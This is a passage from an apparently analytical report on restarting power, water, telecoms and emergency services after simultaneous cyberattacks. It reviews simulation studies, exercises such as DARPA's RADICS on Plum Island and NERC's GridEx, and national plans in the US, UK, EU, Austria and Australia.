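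The benefit is harder to obtain when services depend on each other. Smith and colleagues simulated 1,000 earthquakes at each of several magnitudes in Shelby County, Tennessee, with control of the power and water networks divided between two operators. When the operators shared complete plans, the results were closer to those of central planning than when each operator decided one step at a time, and the advantage grew with the damage.

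But the operators could not always settle on plans, because each kept revising its own to suit the other's latest version. Smith and colleagues proved that this can go on forever. Judging by six rounds of revision, the operators failed to settle in only one of the 1,000 magnitude 7 earthquakes, but they failed much more often in stronger ones. When they failed to settle, costs tended to rise as the rounds continued. After a simultaneous attack, it may be better for the operator that most others depend on to commit to a plan early than for the operators to keep negotiating.

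Part of central planning's advantage in the Shelby County study came from moving repair resources between the two networks. Moving line crews and plumbers this way is rarely practical, but it may be more practical to move people who rebuild control systems, since utilities use many of the same kinds of controllers.

The evidence for joint planning is encouraging but narrow. Both studies simulated natural disasters with physical damage, and neither tested the plans in a real recovery. *A Review on Response Strategies in Infrastructure Network Restoration* (2024) also found relatively few papers on restoring water, gas and oil networks.

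### Planning when nobody knows what works

Nazari and colleagues point out that most methods for scheduling repairs assume operators can see the whole system and know what is damaged. After a cyberattack, a plan based on that assumption might send power through a substation whose breaker no longer responds to commands.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, combined software that plans a black start with a simulated grid and a simulated operator (Stamber, Arguello and colleagues, 2022, *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Intentional Threats*). The simulated operator sees only the information it requests. It checks whether the grid is stable after each stage and stops if the grid does not respond as expected.

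On a test grid with three generators and six lines, the software's plans restored all customers in four to eight periods when crews could connect three lines per period, and in nine to twelve when they could connect only one. The number of lines per period mattered much less for the simulated operator, because it had to wait for the grid to settle after each connection. When all three generators were capable of a black start, it made its last connection after about 1,100 seconds with three lines per period and about 1,175 with one.

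On a larger test grid with 99 generators, the software took more than seven days to find a plan within 10 percent of the best possible one. The simulated operator then stalled at around the eighth period of a plan that needed about 50 periods to restore all customers. Faults in the simplified grid simulation may have caused the stall, so it is weak evidence of how a real operator would perform.

Newer computers and algorithms may be much faster, but a control room still couldn't wait days for a plan. Stamber and colleagues suggest preparing a library of plans in advance, built from reusable parts. If one island failed to respond as planned, staff could replace that part of the plan and continue elsewhere. This looks sensible for cyberattacks, but the project left tests with corrupted information to future work, so it doesn't show how much false readings would slow a restoration.

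### Why a fixed priority list can fail

A priority list is much easier to use than optimisation software, and staff can keep it on paper. But the best order can change as more power becomes available.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency*, studied this problem for data centres by simulating a city in which hospitals, banks, the water system and other users need both electricity and computing. One strategy gave the data centre a fixed priority, either high or low. The other recalculated the data centre's share of the power at each stage, taking into account what other users could do with the computing it provided. The scores below run from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (normal service).

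| Power available | Data centre low on a fixed list | Data centre high on a fixed list | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of normal | 0.166 | 0 | 0.220 |
| 60% of normal | 0.273 | 0.502 | 0.610 |
| 80% of normal | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.761 |
| Average over all stages | 0.449 | 0.433 | 0.553 |

The joint plan's average was 23.2 percent higher than the low-priority list's and 27.7 percent higher than the high-priority list's. When power was very scarce, the high-priority list gave all of it to the data centre, which then had plenty of computing available, but users had no electricity. With more power available, the low-priority list left users with electricity but too little computing. The joint plan gave the data centre nothing at first and increased its share later.

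Operators may be able to get much of this gain without an optimiser. An operator who used the low-priority list at 40 and 80 percent and the high-priority list at 60 percent would close about half the gap between the better fixed list and the joint plan at those three levels. Two or three paper lists, each for a different amount of available power, might therefore be a good compromise.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Zheng and Yang chose how important each user was themselves. They also left out the data centre's batteries and generators, the layout of the grid and the time each step takes. A data centre with two days of diesel could wait much longer for grid power than the one in their study.

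### Whose needs come first

Planners have to decide what a restoration is for before they can optimise the order of repairs. If the aim is to restore the most customers soonest, crews should start with the jobs that reconnect the most customers per hour of work. Suppose one repair takes an hour and reconnects 1,000 customers, and another takes ten hours and reconnects 5,000. Doing the short repair first results in 56,000 customer-hours without power, compared with 61,000 if the long one is done first. This rule is easy to defend in public, but it leaves remote households until last, and it counts a gas compressor as one customer even though many others may depend on it.

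Saving lives depends more on deadlines. A hospital with three days of fuel can wait longer than a telephone exchange that handles emergency calls and has five hours of battery left. If one crew can meet every deadline on a set of independent jobs, it can do so by always taking the job with the earliest deadline first. Officials therefore need to know how long each site can last as well as how important it is.

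Giving priority to jobs that other services depend on can conflict with both of these aims. In the five-job example, rebuilding power control reconnects nobody directly, but wider generation cannot start without it. Planners can roughly allow for this by crediting each job with all the customers who cannot get service until it is finished.

Defence needs also affect the order, particularly if the attack is part of a war. A government may want to restore power to ports and military bases before homes. Bases with their own generators may not need grid power in the first hours, but the civilian telecoms they use might.

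The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates US disaster response, groups essential services into eight "community lifelines": safety and security; food, hydration and shelter; health and medical; energy; communications; transportation; hazardous materials; and water systems. Officials give each lifeline a colour for its condition, including grey for unknown, which they might need often after a cyberattack. The first goal is to stabilise each lifeline by any available means, such as bottled water or a borrowed generator. Officials can use the lifelines to see what is missing, but grid operators can't use them to decide which substation to energise next.

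In their July 2026 guidance on isolation, Australia and its international partners tell operators to identify critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and to set delivery targets based on their needs, for example in megawatts or gallons of water a day. A target is more useful than a rank because planners can add targets up. If an operator has 500 MW available and has promised 40 MW to each of 15 critical customers, it can find out before an attack that it has promised 100 MW too much.

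No single rule serves all these aims, but it is reasonable to start with sites that are about to run out of backup power and whose loss would lead to deaths or stop the restart. Generators and fuel deliveries can keep many of them running. Meanwhile, specialists can work on the critical path, and crews who cannot help with either task can reconnect as many customers as possible.

### Competing for the same people and supplies

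The July guidance predicts that operators in a crisis will compete for vendors, incident responders, fuel, chemicals and the integrators that assemble control systems. It advises operators to check what their contracts promise about priority support and to make sure they can isolate their systems and carry out initial recovery without outside help.

A priority contract helps less when many customers have one. Suppose a vendor has six engineers and 30 customers, and each rebuild takes one engineer two days. The first six customers are done on day 2 and the last six on day 10. If 20 of the 30 have paid for priority, some of those 20 will still wait until day 8. Isolation slows the queue because it cuts off the connections engineers would use to help remotely. If every job also takes a day of travel, the last customers wait until day 15.

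Vendors could shorten the queue by preparing one verified copy of the software for all customers with the same equipment. They also need somebody to tell them which customers to help first. A vendor knows who has paid for priority, but it probably doesn't know that one small customer controls the gas supply to a black-start station. The public agency that holds that information needs a way to share it with the vendor, and preferably an agreement that lets the vendor act on it without breaching other contracts.

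Fuel is easier to share between sites than specialists are, because a delivery can be divided. If ten sites each burn 1,000 litres a day, a 10,000-litre tanker can supply one of them for ten days or all of them for one day. Smaller deliveries keep more sites running but need more driving, so they work best when the sites are close together and another tanker is coming.

Some chemical factories may need power early because other services depend on their products. For example, many water plants disinfect with chlorine, which manufacturers make by passing electricity through salt water. If the water plants' stocks are low, a chlorine factory might deserve power before much larger factories.

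### The limits of mutual aid

American power companies routinely lend one another line crews after storms, because a storm leaves most utilities undamaged and a line worker can do much the same job in another state.

The next table shows how quickly such help could run out after a widespread attack. It assumes that 20 utilities have ten control-system specialists each and that an attacked utility needs 25. These numbers are invented too.

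| Utilities attacked | Specialists needed | Available if the others lend a fifth of theirs | Available if the others lend none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 56 | 20 |
| 5 | 125 | 80 | 50 |
| 10 | 250 | 120 | 100 |
| 20 | 500 | 200 | 200 |

Mutual aid can cover an attack on two utilities, but not an attack on five. Utilities' willingness to lend aid matters most when few of them are hit, though even then, fear of being attacked next could make them less willing. If all 20 are hit, none can lend aid, and the only choice left is which utilities to help first.

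Visiting specialists may also be less useful than visiting line crews. They need to learn how the local control system is arranged and get passwords and permission to work on it, and their laptops could introduce malware. It may be more practical to borrow qualified people to operate substations and pumping stations by hand, which would free local engineers to rebuild the systems they know.

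## What have exercises shown?

In trials on an island off New York, engineers restarted a small but real grid while a team of hackers attacked it. Three successive rounds of large simulated attacks on the North American grid have each led to calls for better communications. But none of the exercises described below disabled real equipment in several industries at once, and none of the live ones lasted longer than a week.

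### What each kind of exercise can prove

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, officials talk through what they would do. They may discover that two agencies each expect the other to make a decision, or that nobody has a supplier's phone number. Tabletops are cheap and can cover any number of sectors, but they don't test whether a generator will start or show how long a crew would need to finish a job.

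In a simulation, staff work through a scenario at their own desks while organisers send them reports of failures. This tests procedures, workload and whether messages reach the right people. The organisers still decide how the equipment behaves.

Live tests use real equipment, so they can reveal unexpected problems. In one, an American utility found that its black-start unit could not energise a large transformer. Live tests of cyberattacks are rare because few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on the systems that serve their customers, according to *Does practice make perfect*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory. The alternative is to build a separate grid to attack, which limits the size of the test.

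### Building a grid to attack

DARPA, the military research agency, ran a programme called RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), which ended in 2020. It aimed to restart a grid without outside power (a black start) during a cyberattack, with the attacker still active. Daily Energy Insider reports that the goal was to restore electrical service within seven days of a major attack.

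Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, said an attack can make a grid behave unexpectedly or give false readings of its condition. In an example from DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), the control room's screens show that a substation has power when it does not, so nobody sees a need to restore the area and it remains without power.

Researchers developed tools to establish the true state of the grid, isolate its healthy parts and diagnose the attack. Some tools relied on physical measurements instead of the grid's digital signals. A team at Columbia University built an emergency network to replace the grid's usual communications during a black start. The university says the network carries voice, text and SCADA traffic.

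DARPA held seven exercises, the first two in laboratories and the other five on Plum Island, a government research site off the eastern end of Long Island. Engineers there built overhead lines and small substations housed in trailers, separate from the island's normal power supply. The fourth exercise, in November 2018, is the best documented because reporters watched part of it.

### Seven days on Plum Island

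The 2018 scenario began a month after a cyberattack had blacked out large parts of the United States, and the backup batteries at power stations and substations were flat. More than 100 people took part. Volunteers from real utilities ran two fictional ones, Utility A and Utility B, each with its own control centre and a diesel generator for the black start. One participant quoted by Sophos counted 18 substations. Seven research teams used their tools to help the volunteers, while a red team playing the attackers tried to stop the recovery.

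On the first day, Utility B received an emergency order from the US energy secretary to keep one building powered, whatever else happened. The order was part of the exercise, but a 2015 law does give the secretary the authority to issue one. In *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, Sobczak (2018) quotes Weiss as saying that such an order takes priority over a utility's normal black-start plan. Inflatable dancing figures on the building, like those at car dealerships, showed from a distance whether it had electricity.

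Utility B started by assuming it could not trust any of its computers. It sent workers to operate the switches by hand, as the Ukrainian companies had done in 2015, which restored power to the building and the substation that fed it. Utility A had to build a cranking path towards Utility B so that the two could support each other. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports that on the sixth day the teams had synchronised the two grids but were struggling to keep them stable.

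Earlier in the week, the researchers had spent an entire day investigating an ordinary grid anomaly that they mistook for an attack, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018). Weiss blamed the setting, saying that researchers stuck on an island and told to expect hackers "get pretty paranoid".

A real utility would have the same problem on a much larger scale. The island's grid had 40 or 50 circuit breakers. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per day of doing something odd but harmless. With 50 breakers, the specialists would see one oddity every two days on average. A utility with 5,000 breakers would see 50 a day and could not spend a day on each. It would need a quick way to decide which oddities to ignore, and would sometimes ignore one that mattered.

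Late on the sixth day, the organisers released a program that wiped data, and the teams had to rebuild many of their network settings. Utility B lost power, while Utility A was still running but under attack. The operators' only option was to send power to the building from Utility A, one substation at a time, and they succeeded by the end of the seventh day.

That success is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the red team adjusted the difficulty, introducing something harder whenever the defenders did well. Defense One therefore describes the operators as almost certain to succeed by a narrow margin. DARPA wanted to find the limits of the tools, not to measure how long a restart takes. The exercise does show that a restart under attack is possible, at least on a small grid with seven research teams helping.

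The island also lacked some of the conditions that make a national restart slow. It is only about three miles long, so crews could reach any substation quickly, whereas the utilities in the 2017 study of restoration without SCADA expected travel to be a serious problem. Its lines ran at 13.2 kilovolts, a voltage typical of local distribution, so crews did not face the voltage problems of long, lightly loaded transmission lines.

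Even so, the tools often needed adjustments from their inventors, who were based across the water on Long Island, so the operators waited an hour or two for the next ferry. After a real attack, the wait could be days, because a few experts would be travelling between many sites. Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect where electricity was flowing. Some other tools worked but presented their results in a form that grid operators could not easily use.

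The utilities also took a few days to start sharing reports of malicious activity with each other during the exercise, according to CyberScoop. An intruder could have used the same method against both in that time.

### What DARPA handed on

By the last exercise, in October 2020, the island had three fictional utilities that had to work out how to supply one another. The exercise lasted five days, and many people took part remotely because of the pandemic. For the first time, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard operated the tools, an important step because tools that only their developers can operate would be of little use in a national emergency. DARPA regards the result as proof that the tools can catch threats on a grid. Its announcement gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or restart times, so outsiders can't judge how well the tools worked.

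Some of the technology has reached utilities. GridState, a monitoring system from the research arm of the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, can check a grid's own reports. It reads the messages between the control system and the equipment. If it sees a command to operate a breaker, it checks for voltage beyond the breaker, works out whether the breaker is open or closed, and alerts the operator. The operator then asks whether anyone in the control room sent the command. If nobody did, a technician goes to the substation and switches the breaker to local control, in which most breakers ignore remote commands.

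T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) reports that GridState had given an accurate picture of the grid in every exercise up to then, but the article's author is chief scientist of the association that developed GridState. The article also says that three cooperatives had installed it and that up to 40 utilities were to test it.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced software that models the flow of power through a damaged grid in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop, work that had taken engineers several days. This speed could remove one obstacle to planning restoration by computer, although the results will still be wrong if the data are wrong.

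Another project, led by the research institute SRI International, designed a physical port through which authorised staff could extract evidence of what happened inside a grid device. Most grid devices have no built-in way to copy this evidence, and removing a device for examination can interrupt service. The port might have helped at the Polish heat and power plant that lost its logs. It is useful only if manufacturers adopt it, and utilities are slow to replace such equipment.

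The US Department of Energy adopted the idea of the island exercise and called its version Liberty Eclipse. The first full-scale exercise was in 2022, and six utilities took part in October 2023, according to the department's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse*. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes the latest full exercise, in which more than 300 people spent five days on the island. Utility staff worked in three teams, using their own tools and procedures. The attacks ranged from clumsy, noisy ones to a stealthy intrusion meant to produce a particular physical effect.

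The emphasis seems to have moved from restarting a dead grid to defending a live one. Huffman describes teams protecting substations that already have power, and nothing like the month-long blackout in the 2018 exercise. This is sensible training for the attacks utilities are most likely to face, but it means fewer people are practising the rarer and harder task of restarting a grid. In 2026 the department offered a training week on the same equipment for public power utilities and electric cooperatives, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents community-owned utilities. Smaller utilities may benefit most, since they are less likely to have their own specialists.

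### GridEx

NERC has run GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, every two years since 2011. In the main part, utilities and other organisations respond from their own premises to a simulated attack. Senior executives and officials then discuss the wider decisions it raises in a tabletop exercise.

GridEx VIII, held in November 2025, simulated a coordinated cyber and physical attack by a hostile state. In one part, several drones attacked two grid facilities, one of them at a nuclear power station. SecurityWeek reports that participation rose by nearly half from the 250-plus organisations of 2023, which implies roughly 370. The number of small and medium-sized utilities taking part rose by 70 percent.

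NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026, and the finding on drones drew the most attention. According to Utility Dive, utilities can detect drones near their sites but are reluctant to stop them in flight, because US law treats drones like any other aircraft. Agencies had also given participants differing guidance about which detection technology was legal. NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to clarify what utilities may use and what help they can expect.

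ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces two other recommendations that bear more directly on recovery. One is that military installations and the electricity industry should develop a shared understanding of how much reliable power critical defence sites need. In 2018, the Plum Island teams had practised following an order to give one such site priority. Seven years later, it was apparently still unclear how much power many of these sites would need, and an operator cannot set aside power for a site without knowing the amount.

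NERC's other recommendation is for better communication processes between the reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, so that the two can keep coordinating in a large emergency. Utility executives deal with the federal government through the council. Communications had also been a theme in the two previous rounds.

| Round | What it found or recommended about communications |
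|---|---|
| GridEx VI, 2021 | Communications were "severely strained", which could practically halt restoration |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | Improve data links between control centres; look for alternative ways to carry voice calls |
| GridEx VIII, 2025 | Improve communication processes between reliability coordinators and the industry's council |

The first row comes from Homeland Security Today and the second from the American Public Power Association. The repetition suggests the problem is hard to fix, or that too few organisations have paid to fix it. The 2023 recommendations were about equipment, but the 2025 recommendation on communications was about who talks to whom. This change could mean the equipment has improved, since Daily Energy Insider reported in 2024 that several participants had begun acting on the GridEx VII recommendations. It could also mean the 2025 scenario strained the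 equipment less.

GridEx is good evidence about coordination because so many organisations take part, but it is much weaker evidence about restart times. Participants can adapt the scenario to their own operations, so a utility can make its test easier. A simulated loss of communications is also milder than a real one, since an exercise spread across a continent presumably needs working networks to run.

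### Exercises across several sectors

The exercise closest to a simultaneous attack was an early tabletop, also called Liberty Eclipse, held in Newport, Rhode Island, on 8 and 9 December 2016. In its scenario, a cyberattack disrupted electricity, petrol, jet fuel and heating oil in several north-eastern states, according to Daily Energy Insider. State energy offices, regulators, emergency managers and private suppliers discussed how they would respond. The Department of Energy's *Liberty Eclipse Energy Cyber Incident Exercise* describes its purpose as informing state agencies, so it did not test whether anyone could restore the services.

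Planners intended to go further in 2018 with a practical test of restarting the grid during a simultaneous attack on electricity, oil and gas, according to Homeland Security Today's *Energy Department to Vet Grid's Ability to Reboot After a Cyberattack*. But reporters who visited the exercise on Plum Island described only electrical equipment. If the oil and gas attacks featured at all, they were probably part of the tabletop exercise that officials held the month before. That exercise ended with a fictional president declaring a grid emergency, which led to the order to protect the building.

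The Department of Energy's Clear Path VIII exercise simulated a major earthquake in Utah that damaged several connected kinds of infrastructure. According to the department, participants worked on who was responsible for what, how to request resources and how to keep each other informed. Those questions would also arise after a cyberattack, but participants could assume more outside help than might be available after simultaneous attacks.

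In 2023, staff at the emergency call centre in Louisville, Kentucky, practised for a combined crisis in an exercise called Operation Red Dawn. They received reports that a radioactive bomb had exploded at an entertainment venue, then learned that hackers had broken into their systems. Officials said they were unsure whether they could keep operating.

### Emergency services without their technology

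Connor, Crooks and Shandler (2026), in *Over-reliant and underprepared*, asked how American emergency services would manage in such a situation. These services matter to recovery because repair crews may need cleared roads and security escorts, and because heart attacks and fires still happen during power cuts. The study uses "operational technology" more broadly than industrial engineers do, to mean the tools responders use, such as dispatch software, radios and vehicle computers.

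The researchers interviewed eight senior officials, one each from three fire departments, three ambulance services and two emergency management departments. These agencies served areas with about 200,000 to 10 million residents. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The officials first answered questions about their preparations, then explained how they would respond to a fictional terrorist attack in which the attackers had also sent responders to false emergencies, overloaded the 911 emergency number and jammed some radios.

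All eight agencies had some plan for working without their usual technology, and six officials described dispatchers switching to pen and paper. Several had experienced failures of 911 or radio service and expected to handle a deliberate one in the same way. One agency had lost most of its communications in a natural disaster, and its crews went out looking for people to rescue.

The officials were less prepared for anything longer or more complicated. Four said their agencies had considered a worst case, but only two of those had written procedures as a result. Only one agency had practised losing technology during an incident. Three officials said newer staff did not know the older methods. After ransomware hit one agency's dispatch software, the dispatchers had to go back to paper, and the official doubted any of them had ever worked that way.

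Shared suppliers were another weakness. The eight agencies used 15 different cloud programs for tasks such as staffing and stock control. Half the agencies had been affected by the same ransomware attack on a staffing software company, so neighbouring agencies that plan to help each other could lose the same service on the same day. One of the affected agencies got by with old material it had been about to destroy.

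Connor and colleagues conclude that the agencies were ready for short disruptions but would probably struggle with long ones, or with combined cyber and physical attacks. This is plausible, but eight interviews are thin support. The agencies were all in the South and West of the United States, mostly in large urban areas, and no police force took part. The study relied on what officials thought would happen and did not test this by switching off a dispatch system. Because the scenario concerned a single incident, the conclusion about long disruptions rests mainly on what the officials said about their plans and training.

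### Which conditions have been tested

The table compares these exercises with five conditions that a country might face at once after a simultaneous attack. The last column shows how long people actually worked, not how long the imagined crisis lasted.

| Exercise | Several sectors down | Communications lost | Active attacker | Real equipment | More than a few days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADICS on Plum Island, 2018 and 2020 | Only power and communications | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | Five to seven days |
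| Liberty Eclipse, latest full exercise | No | Not reported | Yes | Yes, on a small scale | Five days |
| GridEx VI to VIII | Mainly the grid | Simulated | Simulated | No | No |
| Liberty Eclipse tabletop, 2016 | Electricity and fuels, in discussion | Not reported | Imagined | No | No |
| Clear Path VIII | Yes, in discussion | Discussed | No | No | No |
| First-responder interviews, 2026 | Emergency calls and radio, in discussion | In discussion | Imagined | No | No |

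RADICS covered the most difficult combination of conditions, with real equipment, an active attacker and no normal communications. But the teams brought their own emergency network, so they avoided the problem of electricity and telecoms each depending on the other.

None of these exercises required two industries to each restart real equipment that the other needed. A live test of electricity and gas together could show, for example, whether a compressor station gets power before the black-start units run out of fuel. So far, only discussion-based exercises have covered an attack that disables several industries.

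Exercises have also left endurance largely untested. Plum Island's scenario began after a month without power, but the volunteers arrived rested and fed, with fuel for their generators. A week-long exercise can show whether a tool works, but not whether a utility can staff dozens of substations around the clock for a month or whether its diesel supplier will still deliver in the third week.

Other exercise series, including Cyber Storm and Jack Voltaic in the United States and LÜKEX in Germany, bring several sectors together. They may fill some of the gaps through discussion or simulation, and governments presumably run unpublished exercises too.

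The Plum Island exercises set human attackers against people restarting a real grid. The attackers had a limited stock of attacks, and in 2018 they prepared about ten days' worth for a seven-day exercise. An attacker with capable AI models might be able to devise new attacks during the restoration. The British tests described earlier used AI models as attackers, but against simulated networks that nobody was defending. There appears to be no public test in which people had to restart real equipment while an AI model attacked it.

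## Do national plans assume that only one sector fails?

Most published plans allow for several sectors failing but assume that one failure caused the others. Typically the power goes out first, and then water, telephones and transport stop for lack of electricity. CI Fortify, Australia's guidance on isolation, begun in 2025, is an exception. Operators who follow it plan for an attacker already inside their networks and for unreliable outside connections, but each operator plans alone. None of the plans described here appears to include a timetable for restarting several damaged sectors together.

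### What a joint restart plan would contain

The statement that a long power cut will affect the water supply correctly describes a dependency, but control room staff cannot act on it. A schedule for a joint restart would list what each service needs from the others, by when, and who has promised to provide it.

An entry with invented numbers might look like this. The power company supplies electricity to a gas storage site by hour 20. The gas company then needs 48 hours to get gas flowing to a black-start power station, which leaves four hours to spare before the station's stored oil runs out at hour 72. If the phone company's plan relied on the same field crew at hour 20, planners would notice the clash before an attack.

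Plans that cover only the effects of a power cut are still useful after an attack, because a hospital without water needs it delivered whatever the cause. They are less useful for restarting a water plant that was attacked too.

### Plans in the United States

Every American transmission operator must have a grid restoration plan, but these plans cover only the electricity sector. *Next for the grid — a national disaster recovery plan* (Behr, 2015) quotes Brian Harrell, a former grid security official at NERC, as saying that the industry made these plans region by region and "not necessarily to meet national or international priorities". Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told Behr that responses to cyberattacks were "much less clear" than those to storms, because utilities might not know whether they were under attack or when an attack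 had ended.

Cooperation has probably improved since then, but each plan still belongs to a single operator. The simulations behind it may assume that other sectors keep working, as the Texas simulations assumed the gas sector would.

FEMA has a wider plan for long power cuts, the *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2017). Its subtitle is "Managing the Cascading Impacts from a Long-Term Power Outage", so it covers several sectors but starts with the failure of one. A newer version (2025) is mainly for federal agencies but also for states and private companies. The annex supplements a general federal plan, FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, which aims for "Unity of Effort through coordination and communication". That could be hard to achieve if an attack has disabled the phones, although the general plan has its own communications annex.

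States have similar plans. South Carolina Emergency Management Division's *Impacts to Community Lifeline Sectors* (2025) contains flowcharts showing how a long power outage would affect each group of essential services. A table lists possible impacts, the information officials would need and the decisions they might face. The state calls this material a starting point rather than a complete list. It should help officials ask the right questions early, but they would still have to work out the order in which to restore services during the emergency.

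The National Cyber Incident Response Plan starts with an attack instead. Its latest final version appears to be from December 2016, and CISA published a draft replacement for comment in December 2024. Under the 2016 plan, the Justice Department leads the investigation of the attackers, mainly through the FBI. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, helps victims deal with damage to their systems, and intelligence agencies provide information about the threat. The plan divides responsibilities but leaves operational details to others.

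A simultaneous attack on power, water and telephones would therefore fall under at least two plans, one for dealing with the intruder and another for dealing with the consequences. The officials using these plans could disagree. For example, investigators might want to leave a substation untouched for a day to preserve evidence, while emergency managers might want it back in service before a hospital runs out of fuel.

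### A warning in 2018 and a request from Congress

In May 2018, the White House's National Security Council asked the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of senior executives who advise the president on infrastructure, to study catastrophic power outages. NIAC's report, published that December, contains the most severe assumptions of any American document about how far an outage could spread.

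NIAC's *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* describes outages with "severe cascading impacts to multiple critical sectors". People might have to manage for up to six months without electricity, transport, fuel, money and healthcare, according to the Washington Examiner's *Start prepping! Electric grid ‘prime target’ of terrorists, ‘profound threat,’ says council* (2018). In a draft of the report, NIAC expected such an outage to "exceed and exhaust mutual aid" because it would affect tens of millions of people across several states.

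Energize Weekly's *U.S. grid unprepared for a catastrophic power outage, says federal infrastructure panel* (2018) reports that the council concluded existing plans would be "outmatched". According to Mondaq's *Presidential council warns nation is unprepared for catastrophic power outage*, the council found that officials generally understood who had which emergency role, but that it was very unclear how they would carry those roles out. It did not consider a lack of legal powers the main problem. The council recommended a national approach to catastrophic power outages, more work on how cascading failures would affect restoration, and an emergency communications system with its own power supply that all sectors could use.

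The council rightly assumed that mutual aid would run out, which few other planners do. But its scenario still begins with a failure of the power grid, possibly caused by a cyberattack. A simultaneous attack could also directly damage the control systems of the water and phone companies.

Congress asked for something closer to a joint restart plan. A law that took effect in January 2021 required the president to produce a plan for the "continuity of the economy" after a severe disruption. The plan was supposed to identify priority systems, including power transmission, communications, payments and pipelines, and set out a framework for restarting them quickly. The idea came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to review the country's cyber defences.

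In 2023 the government responded, in substance, that existing plans and emergency arrangements already covered most of the task and that a separate plan was unnecessary. Former commission staff objected. The government's position has some merit, because officials in a crisis are more likely to use a plan they already know than a new one. But the existing plans don't contain the order of priority that Congress had asked for, which was the hardest part of the task.

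### Britain, the European Union and Austria

Britain's restoration standard also covers only electricity, but unlike the American standards it sets deadlines. The 2023 edition of the government's National Risk Register has a broader scenario, though again the power fails first. The loss of power is nationwide and spreads to telecoms, water, sewage, fuel and gas, and the register warns that critical services could take months to return to normal if there is serious damage. The register describes risks but does not set an order for restarting services.

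The European Union's binding code on restoring electricity also covers a single sector. It requires the operators and major grid users involved in a restoration to have voice links with at least 24 hours of backup power. Other sectors come under a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical organisations. Governments must consider how sectors depend on one another when they assess risks under that directive, and the organisations must then prepare their own resilience plans. Cybersecurity comes mostly under a separate directive, NIS2, so the division between physical consequences and cyberattacks looks much like the American one.

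Austria has paid unusual attention to long blackouts for a country of about nine million people. Its grid operator has estimated that it could restore power in roughly 24 to 30 hours, helped by hydroelectric stations in the Alps. Herbert Saurugg, an Austrian specialist in blackout preparation, argues that telephone and internet service would take several more days to return, and that normal deliveries of goods could take weeks. The army has been working to make many of its barracks self-sufficient for two weeks so they can support nearby emergency services.

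Saurugg's phases suit a simultaneous attack better than a plan that ends when power returns, because they give telecoms a separate recovery time. But the phases still start from a single blackout, and Austria is well connected to its neighbours' grids. Austria's estimate of about a day would be much less reliable if those neighbours were also under attack or if the grid operator could not trust its control systems.

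### Australia's CI Fortify

The Australian Signals Directorate released the first CI Fortify guidance in October 2025. It assumes that an attacker may already be inside an operator's systems and may act during a war or another crisis. Operators first have to decide which of their services are critical, meaning services that Australians need to survive or that support national security or economic stability. They then identify the operational technology (OT) and supporting systems that each service cannot run without.

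Operators also need an up-to-date inventory of equipment, with each item's location and dependencies, and a list of the points where they could cut connections. The two main goals come next: keeping vital systems isolated for three months while still providing the service, and being able to rebuild those systems completely.

An isolated operator can provide less than its normal service. The guidance tells operators to put critical services first, even if others suffer, and to work out the minimum they need to restart a critical function. A rebuilt system might do far less than the original and rely on manual work. The guidance also says that operators may struggle to isolate themselves completely at first, depending on their networks, business processes and staffing.

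### The American version and the joint guide

CISA issued its own version on 5 May 2026. Its most important instruction for recovery is to assume that telecoms, internet service, vendors and other suppliers "will be unreliable", and that attackers "will have some access to the OT network", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators should be able to run safely in isolation for weeks to months. If the isolation fails, they should be able to replace damaged systems or switch to manual operation. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* notes that operators are supposed to restore compromised systems while still isolated, which rules out waiting for a vendor to connect remotely.

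The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the guidance's four steps for isolation. Operators decide which customers they must keep supplying and how much those customers need. They work out which equipment is vital to that supply, and update their procedures so that staff can run it safely while it is isolated. Finally, they follow announcements from CISA and the federal agency responsible for their sector, such as the Department of Energy, and set up backup ways to reach them. CISA also wants equipment vendors to remove obstacles to isolation and recovery.

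Acting director Nick Andersen said that the advice would work differently across sectors. A power or transport company with reduced capacity can choose to serve one customer ahead of another, but water systems are not designed to do this. A water utility may therefore have to keep supplying a whole district to get water to a single military base in it.

In July, Australia and several partners, including the United States, published a more technical guide. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists its six steps as follows.

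| Step | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies the systems and networks that a critical service needs |
| 2 | Identifies critical customers and sets a delivery target for them |
| 3 | Groups systems by how critical they are and how far staff can trust them |
| 4 | Maps every connection to the vital systems and finds places to cut it |
| 5 | Builds separate equipment and the means to disconnect |
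| 6 | Writes an isolation plan and tests it |

Operators can disconnect in stages. In the guide's example, a fictional electricity transmission company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own offices, and then cuts the links between office computers and OT. Next it drops its less important connections to other companies' control systems, and the last stage is complete isolation. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage, so that managers don't argue about it during an attack.

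Operators with sites spread over a large area may find physical isolation impractical because they often need a telecoms company to carry their data. The guide tells these operators to encrypt the data, treat the carrier's network as possibly hostile, and consider an emergency plan for losing that network.

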